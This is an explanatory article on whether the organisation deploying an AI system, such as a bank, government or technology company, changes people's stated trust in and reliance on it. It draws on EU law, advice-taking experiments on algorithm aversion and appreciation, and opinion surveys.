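# How the identity of an AI's deployer shapes public willingness to rely on it

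## Who is an AI's deployer, and what counts as relying on it?

The deployer of an AI system is the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority, whether or not it built the system. Banks, police forces and tax offices can all deploy AI, and many organisations get the underlying technology from outside software companies, so people often meet much the same software under different names. Researchers in psychology, political science and information systems study whether people approve of an AI system, say they trust it, or act on its output more readily when one organisation runs it than when another does. The answer matters for regulation because if people take advice from every deployer equally readily, they have little defence against one whose advice is careless or serves its own interests.

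### Four roles around one chatbot

The Spanish bank BBVA offers its customers a virtual assistant called Blue, which helps them manage cards and accounts and answers plain-language questions. Blue runs on models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI is the developer, the organisation that built and trained the models. BBVA is the deployer because it chose to offer the models to its customers and is responsible for the service.

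Other banks have made similar arrangements. The British bank Starling launched an assistant in March 2026 that can set up savings goals and organise bill payments when a customer asks it to. The earlier Starling tools that it absorbed ran on Google's Gemini models, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026). In Brazil, Itaú uses OpenAI's technology for an assistant called ia.i. About 300,000 customers had it in the first phase, and the bank aims to offer it to all its customers by the end of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026).

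An overseer is a public body that can inspect and punish a deployer or developer. Starling's overseers include the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, which fined the bank £29 million in October 2024 for failures in its money-laundering and sanctions checks between 2017 and 2023. The fine predated the assistant and did not concern AI, but it illustrates a power over the deployer that no individual customer has.

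The beneficiary is whoever profits when people act on the system's output. CaixaBank, another Spanish bank, uses an AI agent based on technology from the American software company Salesforce. The agent answers customers' questions and guides them through an application to the second-to-last step, where a human specialist takes over or the customer finishes alone. It will cover around 40 products, including loans and savings products. In April 2026, CaixaBank presented it as a key step in its strategy to increase digital sales. The bank is therefore both deployer and beneficiary, and it has a conflict of interest because it gains if a customer takes out a loan that may not be their best choice. This gives the bank a reason to want certain answers, but it isn't evidence that the agent gives bad advice.

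An AI's deployer and its beneficiary can also be different organisations. For example, a public job centre might deploy a chatbot that recommends training courses at a private college, which collects the fees. The distinction between developer and deployer can be unclear too. BBVA is exploring ways for customers to reach the bank from inside ChatGPT, and it is not obvious which company a customer would then think is in charge of the conversation.

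### The definition in EU law

In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the European Union's AI Act defines a deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a "personal non-professional activity". BBVA is a deployer under this definition, but a customer who asks Blue about a lost card is not, because the customer acts in a private capacity.

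The word "deployer" is nearly new to EU law. Yesiltuna (2026) found only one earlier appearance, in a non-binding recital of the Payment Services Directive, and compared the AI Act's final definition with an earlier wording that called the same party the "user". The change avoids confusion, since most people would take the user of a bank's chatbot to be the customer. The Act's preamble also acknowledges that a system's use may affect people other than the deployer (*Recital 13 Deployer*, ai-act-law.eu).

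The Act's nearest term to developer is "provider", which covers a body that develops an AI system or model, and also one that has a system developed and then puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A bank that commissions an assistant and puts its own brand on it could therefore be both provider and deployer, while the company that trained the model remains the model's provider. The Act also names an overseer, the national "market surveillance authority". Article 3 defines no term for the party that profits. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service revised in October 2026, the EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, parts of it already apply, and it takes full effect in 2028.

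### Support, stated trust, reliance and deference

In June 2025 Itaú gave an initial 10,000 clients access to an AI agent that makes personalised investment recommendations (Itaú, 2025). Researchers studying how people respond to such an agent could measure at least four things, and the results might differ.

Support is approval of a proposed use of AI. Researchers usually measure it on a five-point scale, such as one from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". A respondent can support AI investment advice without intending to take any. Support is also narrower than perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an institution has the right to decide in the way it does.

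Stated trust is the confidence people report in a system or an organisation when asked. In *How banks can stay ahead on financial advice in the AI era*, Ni (2026) reported survey data in which consumers increasingly say they trust third-party AI tools nearly as much as their own bank. This result does not show whether the same consumers would move their savings on a chatbot's recommendation.

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, such as by moving the savings. Only behaviour can measure it, and some figures about behaviour don't. Itaú's assistant, ia.i, is available to 300,000 customers, but that figure doesn't measure reliance because a customer can open an assistant, read its answer and ignore it.

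Deference means adopting the system's judgement in place of one's own without checking the reasons for it. It is harder to observe because a researcher has to establish that a person did not check. Two clients may follow a recommendation in full, one after reading the fund's charges and the other without looking at them. They relied on the agent equally, but only the second deferred to it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record whether people open the supporting information, or plant a visible error in the advice and count how many people follow the advice anyway.

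The distinction between attitude and action has a basis in older management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Only acting on that willingness carries risk, and they proposed that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. A client whose trust in a bank stays the same might therefore let its AI assistant explain a card fee but not choose a pension fund, because the second seems riskier.

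People can also act without trust. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of an employee who cooperates with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. They noted that a lack of alternatives can have the same effect. A customer whose local branch has closed may use the chatbot because there is no other option. For these reasons, they wanted researchers to measure willingness with surveys or similar methods, and risk-taking by actual behaviour.

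### Measuring reliance with the judge-advisor task

Researchers often measure reliance with the judge-advisor task, an experiment in which a participant answers a question, sees a piece of advice and then answers again. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three such experiments with 1,500 participants in all. They showed people photographs of crowds and asked how many people were in each. They labelled the advice as either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...", with no further description of either source.

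The usual score is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 40 people, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55. The participant has moved 15 of the 20 steps towards the advice, so the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. A participant who stays at 40 scores 0, one who settles on 50 scores 0.5, and one who switches to 60 scores 1. Scores can also fall outside this range. A final answer of 35 gives −0.25 because the participant has moved away from the advice.

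The formula is unreliable when the first guess is close to the advice. With a first guess of 40, advice of 41 and a final answer of 43, the weight is 3, although the participant barely changed their answer. If the first guess equals the advice, the denominator is zero and there is no score. Yes-or-no questions have no distance to measure, so researchers count how often people switch to the advised answer.

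Whether a high weight of advice is good depends on the quality of the advice. In the first two experiments by Bogert and colleagues, the advice was always correct, so adopting it completely gave a perfect answer. In the third, half of the advice was 100% too high, and adopting that advice completely gave an answer double the true number. The weight of advice also doesn't show whether people deferred, because it measures how far they moved their estimates toward the advice, not whether they recounted the crowd first.

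To study deployers with this task, a researcher keeps the advice the same and changes the organisation named as its source. Suppose participants give an average weight of 0.60 to advice from "your bank" and 0.45 to the same advice from "a foreign company" (these figures are invented). On average, they moved their estimates 15 percentage points less of the way towards the advice when it was attributed to the foreign company.

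### Varying the deployer at random

Surveys can also vary the deployer. In a vignette experiment, randomly chosen groups read descriptions that differ in one or more details. One group might read that a sheriff's office plans to use an AI system, while another reads that the national government plans to use the same system. Both groups then rate their support.

A conjoint experiment varies several attributes of an AI system at once, such as its deployer, purpose and error rate. Respondents often see two system profiles side by side and choose between them. Because researchers randomize each attribute independently, they can estimate the deployer's average effect across the purposes and error rates in the study.

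Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, used a vignette design that described AI companies by five attributes, each with three levels, for a total of 243 possible descriptions. That was too many for one person to judge carefully, so they divided the descriptions among nine groups. Each participant rated 40 descriptions. The first 13 were practice, though participants did not know this, and the other 27 counted towards the results.

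Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they read. If their average answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference. An ordinary survey does not support that conclusion, because people who say they trust their bank's AI more than a foreign company's may be thinking of two different systems, and customers who chose a bank may have trusted it to begin with.

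Bogert and colleagues checked whether their groups were alike to begin with. Across all questions, participants who received algorithmic advice were more confident in their first guesses than those who received the crowd's advice. On the first question, before anyone had seen advice, confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. The overall gap therefore probably came from the advice rather than from existing differences between participants.

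Randomisation does not explain why a label has an effect. "Sheriff's office" brings to mind arrests, local elections and perhaps a particular sheriff, and respondents may also assume that its software is worse than a federal agency's. To rule out this last possibility, an experimenter has to state the system's accuracy in every description. The result is also an average for the people and wording in the study, and some respondents may react the opposite way.

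### Three grounds for trusting an organisation

A label could affect trust through several beliefs about the organisation behind it. Earlier researchers had each named between one and ten grounds for trusting someone, and Mayer and colleagues reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain, so a person may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important client. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A firm that pursued profit at any cost would be consistent, but most people would not credit it with integrity.

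Mayer and colleagues built their model for one individual who trusts another, and later researchers extended it to organisations. It still fits a deployer better than software, because its definition of trust requires a party that people perceive as acting of its own will. Mayer and colleagues used the example of a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain. The farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. By this definition, a customer who acts on Blue's answer may be trusting BBVA and only taking a risk on the software.

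Suppose a bank's assistant passes to a debt-advice charity with its software unchanged. Its ability may still change, because the deployer also supplies data and staff. The bank can connect the model to a customer's transactions, whereas the charity may see only what the client types in. But the charity's staff may be better at spotting a wrong answer about insolvency. People could therefore reasonably expect different results from the two.

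Benevolence differs more clearly between deployers. A bank that sells loans gains when the assistant's user borrows, unlike a charity with nothing to sell. The model may give the same advice about consolidating debts for both, but the user has more reason to question the bank's motives.

Integrity depends on the deployer's principles and record. Starling made its assistant optional and promised that customer data would stay within its Google Cloud environment and would not train the underlying models. How much customers believe this may depend on what they know of Starling, including the 2024 fine, and has little to do with Gemini's technical quality. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before people have seen how the other party treats them, which would make reputation especially important for an unfamiliar deployer. They also warned that strong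 external control can stop trust from developing, because people then attribute good conduct to the control. A customer might therefore use Starling's assistant because a regulator watches the bank, without gaining any trust in the bank itself.

Identical software can therefore deserve more trust in one organisation's hands than in another's, and trust that follows such differences is called calibrated trust.

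In an experiment by Prissé and colleagues, transparency and benevolence raised trust in AI companies the most. Adherence to outside standards, their measure of integrity, also helped, while data quality and reliability mattered less. The ranking of ability, benevolence and integrity is less clear, because they classed transparency as part of ability, while Mayer and colleagues linked openness to integrity or benevolence. The wording may also have hidden an effect of data quality, because in the description meant to be most favourable, the company trained its system on "a limited amount of data", which a layperson could easily read as a fault. Participants rated companies that produce AI, so the results concern stated trust in developers and don't show what people do when a bank or a sheriff's office runs the system.

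## Do people avoid or prefer AI advice when no deployer is named?

The best-known experiments on advice from machines compare a machine with a person and don't say which organisation runs the machine. Researchers long disagreed about what these experiments showed. Some found algorithm aversion, in which people give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and others found the reverse, algorithm appreciation. Later experiments produced both results, depending on how researchers described the two advisers and what each offered. These experiments provide a baseline for studying deployers, but they don't measure the effect of naming one.

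### Aversion after a visible error

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl wrote that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts, and that the experts did not believe it. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), decades passed before anyone tested this mistrust in an experiment.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made the term popular. In its experiments, participants chose whether a statistical model or a human, either themselves or another participant, would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. In one task, they forecast a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by the number of airline passengers who departed from it in 2011. Before choosing, some participants saw how well the model had done, how well the human had done, or both, while a control group saw neither.

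People who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to choose it, even those who had watched it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Avoiding the model cost them money because it was more accurate on average.

Logg and colleagues pointed out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, participants who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Dietvorst and colleagues had described what happens after people see an algorithm err, but many later papers cited them as if they had shown a general dislike of algorithms. When Logg and colleagues repeated the control condition of the airline task, 66% of 197 participants chose the model's estimate over their own.

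A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. So part of the aversion may have been reluctance to give up control.

### Appreciation before any feedback

Logg and colleagues used the judge-advisor task. The advice was the average guess of earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm. In the first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All were advised that he weighed 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Participants moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought people had.

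The difference recurred in less mathematical tasks, such as predicting how attractive one stranger would find another.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "people" | Weight of advice, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a man's weight (new sample) | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
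| Another visual estimate | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Academics expected the opposite. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a mailing list on judgement and decision-making, and offered prizes for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight.

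The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. In the airline task, 88% chose the model over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. The preference disappeared among experts. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label, and made less accurate forecasts than lay people who received the same algorithmic advice. In the first experiment, people who were less comfortable with numbers also relied less on the algorithm.

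Even the lay participants who appreciated the algorithm relied on it too little. In the last experiment in the table, they read that it had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. One more guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so they should have adopted the advice completely, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg and colleagues measured reliance before people had any feedback, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen mistakes. Both papers also predate ChatGPT. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, which was the most common kind of answer. Their results show how people treated a calculation, and people may treat a chatbot that writes fluent sentences and explains itself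 differently.

### What participants knew about the algorithm's origins

Neither paper's airline task named a deployer. Participants read that "experienced transportation analysts" had developed the model and that "thoughtful analysts" had put it together, which presented its developers as competent but left them anonymous. Participants in the 2016 follow-up likewise chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built.

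In the other experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants learned even less about the algorithm. The song forecast came with the words "An algorithm estimated", and the national security professionals read "The estimate from an algorithm is". They also read about the Good Judgment Open, a forecasting tournament hosted by academic researchers, but the description did not say who ran the algorithm.

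The research team supplied all the advice in these experiments, and participants may have assumed this. They had little reason to suspect the team's motives, because accurate answers earned them a bonus or a better chance in a raffle, and nobody visibly gained if they followed bad advice. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the experiments almost exclusively tested beliefs about ability, rather than benevolence or integrity.

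### Reversing the result with a new description

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, compared the wording of earlier studies. They found that the human adviser was usually a doctor, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person" in studies that reported aversion to AI advice, and another participant in studies that reported appreciation.

They tested this explanation with two nearly identical experiments. Participants answered questions such as how many shapes in a picture were green triangles, saw a suggestion and answered again. The suggestion was always the participant's first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9. This kept the advice at a similar distance from everyone's first answer and avoided the distortion that arises when the two are very close. The suggestion also contained no information about the right answer, so only the description could make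 one adviser seem better than the other.

In the first experiment, the advisers were an "Artificial Intelligence System" with a name such as Galaxy II and another worker from Amazon's online labour marketplace, Mechanical Turk. Both were described as having outscored most participants in an earlier experiment. People moved 57% of the way towards the AI's suggestions and 45% towards the worker's. The second experiment replaced the worker with a group of experts with years of experience, and the AI with an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. People moved 58% of the way towards the experts' suggestions and 45% towards the algorithm's.

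In a third experiment, Hou and Jung used three descriptions of humans and three of machines. The average influence of the advice ranged from 0.41 for the worker to 0.69 for the experts, with the machines between 0.51 and 0.61. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the other two humans. Going by the averages alone, a researcher would have reported appreciation when comparing the AI with the worker, but aversion when comparing the algorithm with the experts.

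The samples were small because Hou and Jung had announced strict rules for excluding careless answers, which left 47 of 120 participants in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They attributed the reversal to perceived competence, since participants' ratings of each adviser's expertise statistically accounted for the difference in influence. But participants rated the advisers after accepting or rejecting their suggestions, so some may have rated an adviser highly because they had just followed its advice.

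One study in Hou and Jung's comparison came close to naming a deployer. Bigman and Gray (2018) described CompNet, a supercomputer that "various government agencies" used, and compared it with a state committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives. Participants were averse to the machine. But both options were tied to the government, and no group read about a company using CompNet, so the study cannot show whether naming the government made people more or less averse to it.

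### What the adviser offers

In most of these experiments, participants had to guess how good each adviser was. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, told participants what return each adviser promised. They asked 211 people in the UK to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or moved the money automatically. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

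The average rating was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. The promised returns mattered far more than whether the adviser was human. The algorithm's return explained about 26% of the variation in ratings and the expert's return about 20%, while control explained 2% or less in each case. When the algorithm's promised return was high and the expert's was low, the average rating rose to 6.20.

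The researchers repeated the study with 210 people who each received £1 to invest. Participants again showed no overall preference for either adviser, and this time only the returns mattered. They chose an adviser with real money at stake, but the published analysis uses their ratings, so it measures attitude more than reliance.

A third study concerned dating and used a match accuracy of 75% or 95% instead of a financial return. People slightly preferred the human (average 3.5), and control over the decision now mattered more than accuracy.

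These comparisons depend on the size of the differences the researchers picked. The gap between 3% and 21% is huge for an investor, and control or a dislike of machines might have mattered more if the gap were smaller. Participants also could not find out who was promising the 21%. A real investor would want to know, because the deployer usually supplies such figures and may earn a fee when people believe them.

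Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separated two reasons why someone might avoid a machine. People may believe that it is less able, or they may dislike using it however able it is. In Antoniou's model, the total aversion is:

aversion = [τq / (τq + τη)] × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

Here μH and μA are the abilities people expect of humans and algorithms, and cH and cA are how much people dislike using each. The fraction is the weight people give to those expectations. It depends on τq, the precision of their expectations about an answer's quality, and τη, the precision with which they can judge the answer itself.

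Suppose people rate human ability two points higher and dislike neither source. If the two precisions are equal, the fraction is 1/2 and the aversion is one point. If people can judge the answer nine times as precisely, the fraction falls to 1/10 and the aversion to 0.2 points. Dislike does not shrink, because it is not multiplied by the fraction. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two causes by comparing easy-to-check answers with hard-to-check ones.

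Antoniou tested this in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. Each marked five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect and earned £0.50 each time they were right. Some people saw questions with clear mathematical answers, and others saw questions that called for judgement. The answers were attributed to economists, to AI chatbots or to no one. On the questions that called for judgement, where aversion to AI should have been strongest, people did not mark significantly more answers as correct when they were attributed to economists rather than chatbots (p = 0.418). On the mathematical questions, Antoniou could rule out a difference of 1.5 or more in the number of answers marked correct minus the number marked incorrect, a scale from −5 to +5.

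The absence of aversion is notable because the human advisers were experts, whom participants in Hou and Jung's second experiment had favored over the algorithm. Participants may have shown no aversion because they could read and judge each answer themselves. Still, fewer than 70 people saw each label for each type of question, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference. Beliefs and dislikes could also have cancelled each other out, though Antoniou saw no sign of this.

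### Results across many studies

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Jackson Lu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and seven co-authors combined the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI would seem in each study's setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. Lu explained in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the task does not seem to need personalisation, and that otherwise they prefer a human.

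This fits the single experiments fairly well. Sales forecasts meet both conditions, while dating may fail the second. But the romantic predictions in *Algorithm appreciation* are harder to explain, because people gave the algorithm more weight there too. Coders, not participants, made the ratings, and the original studies differed in many other ways, so the pattern across them does not prove that capability and personalisation caused the preferences.

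The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* shows that Lu and colleagues also recorded whether each study measured behaviour or an attitude. However, the two main variables in their theory describe the machine and the task. In this theory, a deployer could matter only indirectly, for instance if people assumed that a hospital's AI was more capable than a supermarket's.

In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments, mainly from 2020 to 2026, and rejected both the claim that people are generally averse to AI and the claim that they generally favor it. Some of the experiments suggest that apparent aversion to AI has little to do with machines. In work by Ivanova-Stenzel, participants underused both human and AI agents, even though both demonstrably outperformed them, seemingly because they wanted to keep the decision for themselves. In an experiment by Chevrier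 and colleagues, by contrast, people followed poor advice more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.

The effect of experience is also less settled than the 2015 paper implied. In that paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing an algorithm perform increased aversion. But Irlenbusch cites forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues in which feedback reduced aversion, as participants learned how their own performance compared with the algorithm's. Repeated feedback may help people notice the algorithm's advantage as well as its errors, although differences between the tasks could also explain the different results.

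### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

People still favour humans for health advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, surveyed 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Each participant read conversations in which a fictional patient asked about eating eggs when you have high cholesterol, chest discomfort and freezing her eggs. The adviser was a licensed nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

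Across the cholesterol and chest discomfort cases, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They also rated whether the patient should take the advice on a four-point scale, with averages of 3.36 for the nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. The two AI systems did not differ significantly on either question.

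The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, and others read accurate advice that went against them, such as eating full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates. The two groups' ratings of whether the patient should take the advice differed by 0.28 points, a larger gap than that between the nurse and either AI. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.18).

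All of these ratings measure stated trust on behalf of a fictional patient, and nobody had to act on the advice. Landrum and colleagues also excluded participants who could not correctly identify the adviser. This ensured that those who remained had noticed the label, but it may exaggerate the label's effect on ordinary users, who often don't check where advice comes from.

The organisation behind an AI could still matter even though the two AI systems tied. Participants read that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT, while the description of the AI nurse named no maker. But ChatGPT was also famous and built for general use, while the AI nurse was unfamiliar and specialised, and these differences could have offset any effect of OpenAI's name. The human nurse answered through an online patient portal, which suggests a clinic or hospital, so some of the nurse's advantage may have come from an institution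 that the AI nurse seemed to lack.

### From human versus machine to one deployer versus another

Comparing a human with a machine shows how people respond to the machine given whatever they assume about the organisation behind it. It does not show how they would respond if the organisation were different.

Suppose, for example, that half the participants in the first weight-guessing experiment silently assumed a bank had supplied the advice, and the other half assumed a foreign company had. Either of the hypothetical patterns below would produce the averages that Logg and colleagues reported, 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people.

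| Weight of advice (invented) | Algorithm, bank | Algorithm, foreign company | People, bank | People, foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer has no effect | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Deployer has a large effect | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

If the deployer has a large effect, people follow the bank's algorithm twice as closely as the foreign company's, but the average preference for algorithms is 0.15 in both rows.

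The groups may also make different assumptions about who is behind the advice. A participant who reads "an algorithm" might picture a technology company, while one who reads "275 other participants" might picture a university study. Some of the apparent appreciation of algorithms could then be a response to an imagined organisation.

In the older experiments, changing only the label on identical advice changed how far people moved towards it, and they generally moved further when the adviser seemed more competent. This supports the prediction that people will rely more on an AI if its deployer's name makes it seem more competent. The experiments are a much weaker guide to how people respond to a deployer they consider competent but self-interested, because the advisers in them had nothing to gain.

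Antoniou's equation could help separate those cases. Antoniou adapted it from a model of gender discrimination, but it works for any two groups, including two deployers. People who rate a foreign company's AI below their bank's only when the answers are hard to check probably doubt the AI's ability. If they still rate it lower when they can see that both answers are equally good, they object to the company itself.

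Irlenbusch argues that people such as job applicants and borrowers already judge an algorithm's likely fairness by the organisation that uses it, because they rarely see its training data or the tests it has passed. But the experiments cited in support mostly compare AI with human evaluators. In a recruitment experiment by Avery and colleagues, telling candidates for a technology job that AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The women may have trusted the AI, or they may have expected human recruiters to be biased. The researchers did not make the same announcement in the name of different employers, so the effect of the employer's reputation is unknown.

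## Which organisations do people say they trust to build and run AI?

Opinion pollsters cover part of what the advice experiments left out by asking people how much confidence they have in a government, a company or a university to handle AI. The answers measure stated trust, not reliance. They are also hard to compare, because some pollsters ask about developing AI and others about using or regulating it, and a person may trust an organisation to do one of these but not the others.

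### Confidence in universities, the military and Facebook in 2018

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, which the polling firm YouGov conducted in June 2018. Each person rated their confidence in five organisations, drawn at random from a list of 15, to develop AI. They then rated their confidence in five organisations from a similar list to manage the development and use of AI in the public's interest.

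University researchers were the most trusted to develop AI, with 50% of people expressing at least "a fair amount" of confidence in them. The US military followed at 49% and technology companies at 44%, while the civilian government scored lower. For managing AI, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies and only 26% in the federal government.

Facebook came last, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it at all. The survey took place two months after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak, but Zhang and Dafoe had found the same distrust in a pilot survey in July 2017, before the scandal. People also had less confidence in each of the big companies to manage AI than in "tech companies" in general. A pollster who asks only about the category may therefore overstate trust in the company that runs a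 system.

Parts of the ranking are out of date. Zhang and Dafoe gave OpenAI as an example of a non-profit, which it was until it announced a "capped-profit" structure in March 2019. Each person rated randomly assigned organisations, but nobody rated a particular AI system, so the percentages don't show how willing people would be to accept the same system from each organisation.

### American opinion in 2026

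Recent US polls cover fewer organisations. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. For the government, 67% answered "not too much" or "none", up from 62% in August 2024. For companies, 59% gave one of those answers in both years.

Within those totals, Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the share of Republicans without confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% between the two surveys, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president during that time. Other things changed too, but many respondents were probably judging whoever held office. If so, a study that names "the US government"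 as the deployer could get different answers after an election.

Trust in the leaders of AI companies is also low. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 24% of Americans had "a lot of" or "some" trust in them and 45% had none. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it. Still, in an October poll described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

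Many people use chatbots even though public confidence in the companies that make them is low. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, and 20% said they used them for medical advice. These figures are self-reported and don't measure reliance.

### Companies and governments in other countries

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is the widest comparison of deployers, covering 47 countries. Researchers surveyed over 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*) and asked how much confidence they had in five types of organisation "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public".

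Universities and healthcare institutions led, with between 78% and 88% of people reporting moderate or high confidence. The other three did less well, particularly in advanced economies:

| Organisation | Advanced economies: moderate or high | Advanced economies: high only | Emerging economies: moderate or high | Emerging economies: high only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies | 64% | 30% | 84% | 55% |
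| Commercial organisations, such as banks and retailers | 60% | 23% | 75% | 39% |
| National government | 58% | 26% | 65% | 39% |

In advanced economies, most people have at least moderate confidence in each of these organisations, but fewer than a third have high confidence in any of them. Whether most people trust them therefore depends on whether moderate confidence counts as trust. Confidence also varies widely between countries. Between 65% and 90% of people in Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China had at least moderate confidence in their government, but in 13 other countries, including the United States, Japan and Italy, at least half did not. The researchers grouped Apple, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and others as "big technology companies", so the answers can't show whether people trusted one more than another.

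Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, which included 28,333 adults outside the United States, covered foreign powers only as regulators of AI. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025). The medians were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). Someone in Spain could distrust the United States as a regulator and still prefer an American chatbot to a Spanish one.

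People seem to have based their answers largely on their general opinion of each power. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Few can have been judging the US record on AI law, since 83% of people in the Melbourne study did not know of any AI law or policy even in their own country.

Small changes of wording may matter too. In the 25-country survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI. In February 2026, only 25% had at least "some" confidence in "the U.S. government" to do so. Opinion may have changed, but the later question also named the government instead of the country and offered more answers. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research mainly from North America and Europe and warned that results depend heavily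 on how pollsters phrase a question, whom they ask and when. It too found that trust in technology companies and governments to manage AI was often low to middling.

### "None of the above"

The surveys so far let people say they trusted every organisation or none. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, a US research organisation, instead asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

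The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked a substantive option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. This is surprising because 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly.

Sargent and colleagues treated "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. The list had no "don't know" option, so people without a view may well have chosen "none of the above" instead. This reading fits their finding that people who attached more importance to US leadership in AI were more likely to choose any of the other six answers over "none of the above", which makes sense if people who care more about the subject have firmer preferences.

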